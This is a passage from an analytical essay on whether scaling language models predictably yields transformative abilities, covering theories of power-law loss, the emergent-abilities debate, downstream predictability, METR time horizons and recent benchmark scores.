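for some α above zero. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n still makes errors on all the rest:

L − E ∝ Σ p_k over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk from n to infinity ∝ n^(−α)

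If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). Suppose a network needs τ examples that use a quantum to learn it. With D training examples in total, it learns the quanta up to the one with p_n = τ/D, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks with α set to 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. The theory predicted that the loss would fall as a power of training time with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected.

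The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 over the six smaller models. Michaud and colleagues left out the seventh, which didn't fit the trend. This implies that the frequencies of the quanta fall with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameter changes would improve each prediction, assuming that similar changes indicate the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which differs from 1.083 by less than their stated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But on the artificial data, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, so it is too imprecise to be much of a test. Most tokens also improved gradually across several model sizes. The theory can explain this if each token depends on many quanta, though Michaud and colleagues concede that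 a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

The theory also predicts how the exponents for parameters and data are related. Given the parameter exponent in the corrected Chinchilla fit, 0.348, it predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. The original fit's data exponent, 0.28, was closer, so correcting the constants made the quantization model look worse. Allowing quanta to differ in size or difficulty might fix the prediction, but it would add another assumption that nobody has measured.

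*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that data statistics set the slope. It predicts data exponents from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The paper reports that these predictions, which use no adjustable constants, closely match the curves of transformers trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia text. This supports the general idea that the data matter, but not the specific claim that knowledge comes in discrete pieces.

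### Keeping rare skills

The quantization model assumes that a small network runs out of capacity. Huang and colleagues studied how that happens during training. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, a small model could not match one about seven times its size that was trained with the best split of compute between model size and training text, no matter how much text the small model was trained on.

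Their toy network learns 32 tasks at once through a shared layer of N neurons. Task k appears with frequency π_k and has several independent features, with feature j carrying a share λ_kj of the task's signal. The utility of a feature is

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

and they prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining loss is the total utility of the features left out, much like the sum in the quantization model. Rare tasks have low utility, and complex tasks spread theirs over many features, so a narrow network tends to drop both. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't help the tasks that narrow networks had failed to learn.

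A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. A wide network soon nearly solves the common tasks, so those tasks stop changing the weights. In a narrow network, the common tasks keep competing for the same neurons. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied its examples in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide ones retained enough to build on. In the simplest case, with one neuron and a learning rate of η, what the network has learned about the rare task shrinks by a factor of e^(−2ηG) over G updates on the common task.

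They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, using the open OLMo training code. They inserted two tasks into ordinary text that was unlikely to contain them otherwise. Both tasks used 100 random tokens, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. One task was to identify which of two tokens had the higher value, and the other was to add their values and give the remainder after division by 100. They kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of training to distinguish learning the rule from memorising examples. The tasks appeared at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches.

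Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, on both familiar and unseen pairs. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes learned it in roughly the same way, and size mainly affected how quickly. When it appeared once per batch of about four million tokens, the smaller models stalled one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

The parameter changes also fitted the theory. Huang and colleagues measured how closely the changes produced by ordinary text matched those that would help the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, though it varied widely between batches, and was practically zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the rare task much less in the larger model.

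This is more direct evidence than a fitted curve because the researchers controlled how often each task appeared. But they tested only two artificial tasks, on models far smaller than today's leading ones. Huang and colleagues also describe reduced interference as one of several causes.

### Crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the fact that language models have far more concepts to represent than they have dimensions. A model can give the most frequent concepts separate directions and ignore the rest, or it can represent nearly all of them with overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

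When their toy network ignored rare concepts, its loss was proportional to the total frequency of those concepts, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. Under strong superposition, the loss came mainly from interference between overlapping directions. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the loss fell at the same rate:

L − E ∝ 1/m

This held for a wide range of frequency distributions, though not for very steep ones. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and fit the rule.

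Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this result with separate arguments about data and the number of layers, ℓ:

L = E + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3)

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so the width and depth terms together fall as N^(−1/3) when width and depth are in the best proportion. The reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6) with the best split of compute. A hundredfold increase in compute would remove 54% of this loss, compared with 56% under the corrected Chinchilla fit.

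Liu and Gore argue that these exponents are fixed and that changes to data or architecture affect only the constants. If so, forecasters could extrapolate the slope with more confidence. But the claim conflicts with the very different exponents for single-cell data, unless those models belong to another class. It is also hard to reconcile with Cagnetta and colleagues, who derived exponents from the text, although both could be right under different training conditions.

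If superposition accounts for most of the fall in loss with scale, larger models mainly represent the same concepts with less interference, instead of acquiring rare skills that smaller models lack.

### Telling the explanations apart

The slope of the loss curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Ticket averaging, variance-limited scaling and superposition all predict that loss falls as 1/width, and both Liu and Tegmark's theory and Liu and Gore's formula give N^(−1/3). As *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out, similar curves can result from too little data, too restricted a representation or incomplete training.

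Experiments on the starting weights would be more informative. If larger models do better because they contain more tickets, small models with different random starting weights should learn different rare skills, and one should sometimes match a much larger model on a particular skill. A small model that starts with a working subnetwork for a rare task should also tend to keep it. If interference is the main problem, ordinary training should gradually destroy that subnetwork, because common tasks need the same weights.

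Only some of this evidence exists. Huang and colleagues' narrow toy networks began to learn the rare task after each batch and then lost it. Because they could start on a solution but couldn't keep it, this result counts against the ticket account, at least for that task. But Michaud and colleagues found that their results varied less smoothly with network size than with data, and suggested that the starting weights might influence which subtasks a network learns. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Edelman and colleagues showing that wider networks are more likely to start with features that partly match the task. Such features would be a modest kind of ticket, and they could help alongside reduced interference. None of these researchers tested whether a working subnetwork put into a small language model would survive pretraining.

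### What rarer skills mean for forecasts

These theories give some reason to expect the loss to keep falling, but each assumes something about scales that nobody has measured. One assumes that the surface keeps the same dimension at finer resolution, another that the frequencies of rarer skills follow the same power law, and the third that overlap remains a main source of error. Michaud and colleagues, for example, estimated their slope from the groups ranked 100th to 1,000th in a model with only 19 million parameters. The theories therefore add only modest support for extrapolation to what the loss measurements already provide.

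These explanations are more useful for thinking about abilities. In the quantization model, a network trained on ten times the data can learn skills ten times as rare, provided it has room for them. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, ten times the parameters would make room for skills about 22 times as rare, so data would be the tighter limit. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. By the same reasoning, if a skill never helps with prediction, training won't push even larger models to learn it. On both this account and Huang and colleagues', the case for short timelines depends on whether and how often transformative skills appear in the training data.

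Developers can change those frequencies, and Huang and colleagues note that adding examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. The examples needn't come from human text. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) found a power law in the frequency of board positions in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Skills may also build on one another, which Michaud and colleagues' simple model leaves out. If a model can produce a rare ability by combining common ones, the frequency of that ability in the training text would not reliably predict when it will appear.

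## Whether lower loss brings predictable new abilities

Even if developers can keep lowering the loss, the argument for short timelines also needs step 3, which says that lower loss brings new abilities. The training loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas success at a task depends on the loss on a few particular tokens, such as the digits of an answer. Testers then score the model's output, and the score can change very differently from the loss on those tokens. Most of the dispute over emergent abilities is about scoring, but forecasters have at least as much trouble predicting the loss on a given task from the average loss.

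### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. In a typical example, scores stay near zero or at the level of guessing as training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rise well above that level. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities appeared.

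| Ability | Model | Training compute, FLOP | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
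| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, the task in the last row. Its developers suspected that this was because it reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. The obstacle turned out to be a lack of scale, as the scaling hypothesis would predict, though this is a single case.

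The thresholds in the table vary between models, and even a well-documented threshold may change when developers use different methods. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do three-digit arithmetic. Wei and colleagues also cite a study in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

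### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer earns credit, the expected score is

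p^L = e^(−Lℓ), where ℓ = −ln p

Here ℓ is the loss on each answer token. The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per answer token, in nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
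| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the all-or-nothing score on ten-token answers jumps from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2 to 0.5. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right would score zero on a test of 100 such questions about nine times in ten, and would then appear to have no ability.

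Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the abilities that one researcher had labelled emergent appeared under just two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, both of which give all-or-nothing credit. Jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The paper also deliberately produced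 jumps in a small image classifier's scores by giving it credit only when it identified several handwritten digits in a row. Selection may also explain some reported jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families give nearly 90,000 curves, some of which will jump by chance.

This explains the arithmetic results well, although errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. But a sum or program that is 80% right is of little use to someone who needs a correct one, so the leap from 11% to 60% matters however researchers plot it. The argument makes the leap less surprising only to a forecaster who knows how p is changing. Schaeffer and colleagues also say they aren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

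### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were no better than chance, but they noted that this didn't predict when the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label, not get a long answer completely right. But multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, so the useful test is to apply a smooth score to multiple-choice questions.

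In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight of the tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, performance improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in each language), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, then climbed gradually.

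For MMLU and C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards the value that ignorance earns. With four options, a model that gives each of them 25% gets

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and the models did no better than that until the loss fell below 2.2. A smooth curve can therefore mean that a model is making fewer confident mistakes, while still knowing nothing about which option is right. This is a good reply to Schaeffer and colleagues because the Brier score was one of their own tests. It covers only two exams, though, and the change is a bend followed by a gradual rise rather than a sudden leap.

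The same experiments provide some of the best support for step 3. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well when they had the same loss, despite having seen different amounts of text. On the eight smoothly improving tasks, the correlation between loss and performance was between −0.96 and −0.99. But Du and colleagues also trained 28 of their smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of these stayed close to guessing on the four harder tests. A forecaster could not have told from those scores that a lower loss would make a difference. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

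*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the mirage argument as the main challenge to emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports another view, from Lu and colleagues, that the supposed new abilities come from memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). That may be true, but it matters little for forecasting, because a forecaster would still have to predict when better use of examples will let a larger model do a task that a smaller one can't.

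### Predictions made in advance

All the curves above describe models that already existed. Predicting a model's performance in advance is a better test, and the best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. The prediction, based on a power law with a floor fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very accurate.

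OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It fitted the formula

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute. This is the quantity that the mirage argument says should change smoothly. If a program is L tokens long and each token is right with probability p, the logarithm of the pass rate is −Lℓ, so a power law in the loss on those tokens becomes a power law in the log pass rate. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, with the problems divided into six groups by difficulty. The predictions for most groups were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

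The exercise has limits that matter a great deal for step 3. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method requires every model in the fit to solve each problem at least once in many attempts. It can therefore predict that larger models will regularly solve a problem that small models solve occasionally, but it can't be used for a problem that small models never solve. The abilities that would make AI transformative may well be ones that small models never show.

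OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, even when luck made the outcome misleading. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted abilities from other test scores instead. They gathered results for 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The results were so closely correlated that a single number for each model captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three numbers captured about 97%. Within each family, the main number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan and colleagues then modelled the score on a new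 task as an S-shaped function of the three numbers:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of the three numbers plus a constant

At the bottom of an S-curve, the score is tiny but grows by a roughly constant factor with each equal step in z. With precise measurements of many weak models, a forecaster can see this growth before the steep part begins. Wei and colleagues' graphs often had only about five models across a huge range of compute, so a steep but smooth curve could look like a sudden jump.

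Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones well on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions remained accurate. With the same approach, they used models that scored more than ten percentage points below GPT-4 to predict its scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row.

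Ruan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that emergent abilities are often predictable. They predicted a model's score on one task from the same model's scores on other tests, which shows that abilities rise together. This doesn't show when a model with those other scores will exist, and the predictions were much worse when they were based on training compute alone. Part of the reason is that model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. A developer can extrapolate within a single family, but only while its methods stay the same.

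### Tasks that don't follow a curve

Success on a few tasks leaves open how typical they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked again at 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They asked whether performance y followed a simple curve in the perplexity x, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

y = a × e^(cx) + b

Performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, rose and then fell, varied too much to fit, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

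The 39% probably underestimates what forecasters could achieve. A sudden breakthrough counts as a failure here, but Ruan and colleagues' S-curve might fit it. Some of the apparent failures also come from narrow data. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one group of models but showed one in a second group with a wider range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues' findings about experimental set-up are harder to dismiss. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and on three the groups' results showed clearly different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer options. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training data seemed better for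 answering questions in conversation. A developer who holds such details fixed can use a law that depends on them, but an outsider can't safely apply it to a different company's next model.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, which Schaeffer and colleagues traced to the probability that models give to the wrong options in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 nats, yet the model now gets wrong a question it used to get right. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every wrong option changes with scale, and the ordinary loss contains almost no information about that.

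### Luck in training

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can also end up with different abilities depending on the random seed, which sets their starting weights. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models from many seeds and found that on some tasks the results split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The chance of landing in the successful group changed smoothly with scale. The split also appeared when they measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so scoring by accuracy doesn't explain it.

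This can also make smooth progress look like a jump. Suppose a run has a 30% chance of acquiring an ability at one size and a 70% chance at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see failure followed by success 49% of the time, and success followed by failure 9% of the time. Averaged over many seeds, the ability rises steadily. Zhao and colleagues found that the same task could produce a smooth curve or a sudden one depending on the seeds, and that runs start to split into successes and failures at sizes well below those at which most succeed.

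*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed this process during training in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The abilities appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task. So some jumps reflect real changes inside the network. The result also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that only the larger models reliably kept what they learned about rare tasks.

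These results may still be compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well, because an exam like MMLU averages over many skills, and good and bad luck on individual skills would mostly cancel out. Nobody has published a comparable test with many seeds at the scale of today's leading models, where even one repeat run would be extremely expensive. If the chance of success approaches certainty as models grow, luck will affect when an ability arrives more than whether it does. But a company that trains one model at its largest size can't average over seeds, so for an ability near its threshold, nobody could predict more than the probability that the model will have it.

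### Whether the claim can be refuted

With this many exceptions, a believer in scaling can explain almost any result. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) develop this worry into a philosophical objection in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. They divide the scaling hypothesis into a weak version, in which the loss falls as a power law in compute, and a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. (Branwen's strong and weak forms instead concern whether researchers still need new algorithms.) The weak version is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling, but they consider it uninteresting unless lower loss also brings ability. The strong version doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when, so if an ability fails to appear, defenders can always say that it needs more scale.

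Taken literally, their weak version is false, because it requires an exponent between 0.1 and 0.35 and the 2020 compute law's exponent is 0.050. Nobody would abandon scaling laws over that, which suggests that refuting even the weak version requires judging which failures matter.

They are right about the strong version as they state it. Before PaLM, a believer could have said that Word in Context only needed a larger model. That turned out to be correct, but failure at any particular size wouldn't have forced the believer to give up the claim. They also define emergent abilities as unpredictable, so an ability that somebody predicts exactly no longer counts as emergent, and a successful prediction can't support the strong version either. Step 3 doesn't depend on this definition. It only requires that the abilities arrive, and an argument about dates is stronger if they arrive predictably.

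Versions of step 3 about particular tests can be refuted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before seeing the results. OpenAI had already done this for GPT-4 and was wrong about the easiest programming problems. Ruan and colleagues had done it a month before Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's paper. The vague version can also lose support, even if no single result refutes it. This would happen if the loss kept falling for several more years while scores on a wide range of hard, unfamiliar tests stayed flat, because that outcome is much more probable if step 3 is false than if it is true.

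Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that we don't know what the tests measure. Human intelligence tests are useful partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and because psychologists have some idea of what the underlying abilities are for. We can't assume either of these things about language models. Ruan and colleagues' results partly address this objection, since scores on very different tests rose together across models. But models with more compute and better data would do better on most tests anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the tests measure an ability that carries over to work outside them.

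### From loss to ability to date

The safest inference from lower loss is that average performance will improve. Gadre and colleagues fitted a power law to the error rate averaged over many tasks, though Lourie and colleagues later found an orderly curve for only 39% of the individual tasks in that study. Irregularities in single tasks partly cancel in an average. Step 3 is well supported for average performance, at least on the kinds of task that researchers have tested.

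Forecasters can sometimes predict a specific ability. This is easier if a test for the ability already exists, weaker models succeed at least occasionally, and the developer keeps the design and data similar. HumanEval and the four tasks used by Ruan and colleagues met most of these conditions. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate when weaker models do no better than guessing even on a smooth score, as with the exams used by Du and colleagues.

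Predicting when an ability will appear is much harder, because the forecaster is uncertain both about the loss at which it will appear and about when models will reach that loss. If an ability could appear anywhere between 0.05 and 0.03 nats of reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla fit implies that the lower loss takes about 18 times as much compute as the higher one, or roughly two years of fourfold annual growth. Du and colleagues' threshold of about 2.2 is approximate and applies only to their own text and tokenizer. Another developer would have to find the threshold again by training models on both sides of it, so the ability would appear before the threshold was known.

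## Whether the abilities that scale brings are the transformative ones

Step 4 of the argument is that the new abilities will include transformative ones, and that these will appear at a loss that training can reach. Most of the tests described so far require only short answers, whereas science and most paid work consist of projects that take days or months. Tests on longer tasks are better evidence, and tasks from AI research are especially relevant because Cotra's lower threshold for transformative AI was the automation of most of that research.

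### How small errors limit long tasks

If a single error ruins a task and a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps is p^t, as it was for an answer t tokens long. The number of steps that the model completes with success rate s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

The table gives H for three success rates.

| Chance that each step is right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
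|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is.

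Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue that errors compound until a long answer is almost certainly wrong. Both arguments assume that every step is equally likely to fail and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested models in practice by giving each one a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, was getting fewer than half of its totals right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Combining several answers from one model did not give the same benefit as size, which is weak evidence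 against averaging as the explanation for why scale helps.

The models became less accurate as they went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy was too generous. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that had learned to reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. By the formula, GPT-5's result requires an accuracy of about 99.97% per step.

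Language models can therefore overcome compounding errors, at least on simple steps. But a new kind of post-training fixed the loss of accuracy after enlarging the models had failed to. Sinha and colleagues also gave the models the plan, so their results don't show whether a model could have made a good one.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length in human working time instead of steps. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this by observing that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The original suite combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the shortest tasks were 66 fragments of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest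 were research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model. It amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the 50% time horizon. The table gives the estimates that Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

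| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's first study put the doubling time at about seven months. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put it at 89 days for models released since 2024, though METR later found an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. Other recent estimates are around four months.

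By early 2026, the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

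METR published an update to its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, titled in part *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

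A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured the trend while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would have overestimated how fast they were improving.

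### The gap between half the time and reliably

A worker who fails half the time is of limited use, and Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's headline figure, the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, obscures this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon on METR's original suite as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If failures came only from a small, constant chance of error at each step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one. It was less than a fifth, probably because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

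Marcus also points out that METR gives no results at 95% or 99%. The two GPT-5 figures imply a β of about 0.82, and extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of just under four minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. These extrapolations are rough, since a few faulty tasks could largely determine the results at such high success rates, but they suggest that GPT-5 was far from working unsupervised.

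The best reply is that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have risen at similar rates. If the same held at 99%, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about eight doublings behind its 50% horizon. That is a lag of less than three years if horizons double every four months, and nearly five years if they double every seven. A lag of this length would be a serious delay for short timelines, but it would not refute them.

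Reliability matters less when the result is easy to check. A model with a 50% chance of proving a theorem has a 94% chance of at least one success in four independent attempts, and a proof checker can identify a correct proof. This doesn't work for a negotiation or a clinical trial, where nobody can make several independent attempts and keep the one that succeeds.

METR's tasks are mostly of the first kind. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a program can grade all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group. A sample like this could shift all the time horizons up or down, but it is less likely to have produced the rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours.

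### Benchmarks that fell quickly

Models have also improved recently on tests outside METR's suite. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve every puzzle, while the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier events. The foundation uses the 62.7% score when comparing GPT-6 Astra with other models.

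FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the benchmark, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

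Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, which allows comparison of models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

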